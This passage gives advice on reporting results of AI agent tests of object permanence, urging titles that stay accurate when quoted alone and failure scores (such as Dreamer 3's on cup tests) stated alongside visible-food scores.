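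Definitions and caveats often disappear when other people cite a result. Summerfield and colleagues note that some researchers called their findings preliminary, but that this doesn't stop others from citing them as firm evidence. The title and summary therefore need the same care as the discussion. "Agent finds hidden food after a blackout in two layouts" is still accurate when quoted alone, whereas "Agent knows that hidden objects exist" depends on a definition the reader may never see.

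Failures need the same treatment. A report of a zero score with hidden food, such as Dreamer 3's on the cup tests, should state the agent's score with visible food in the same sentence.
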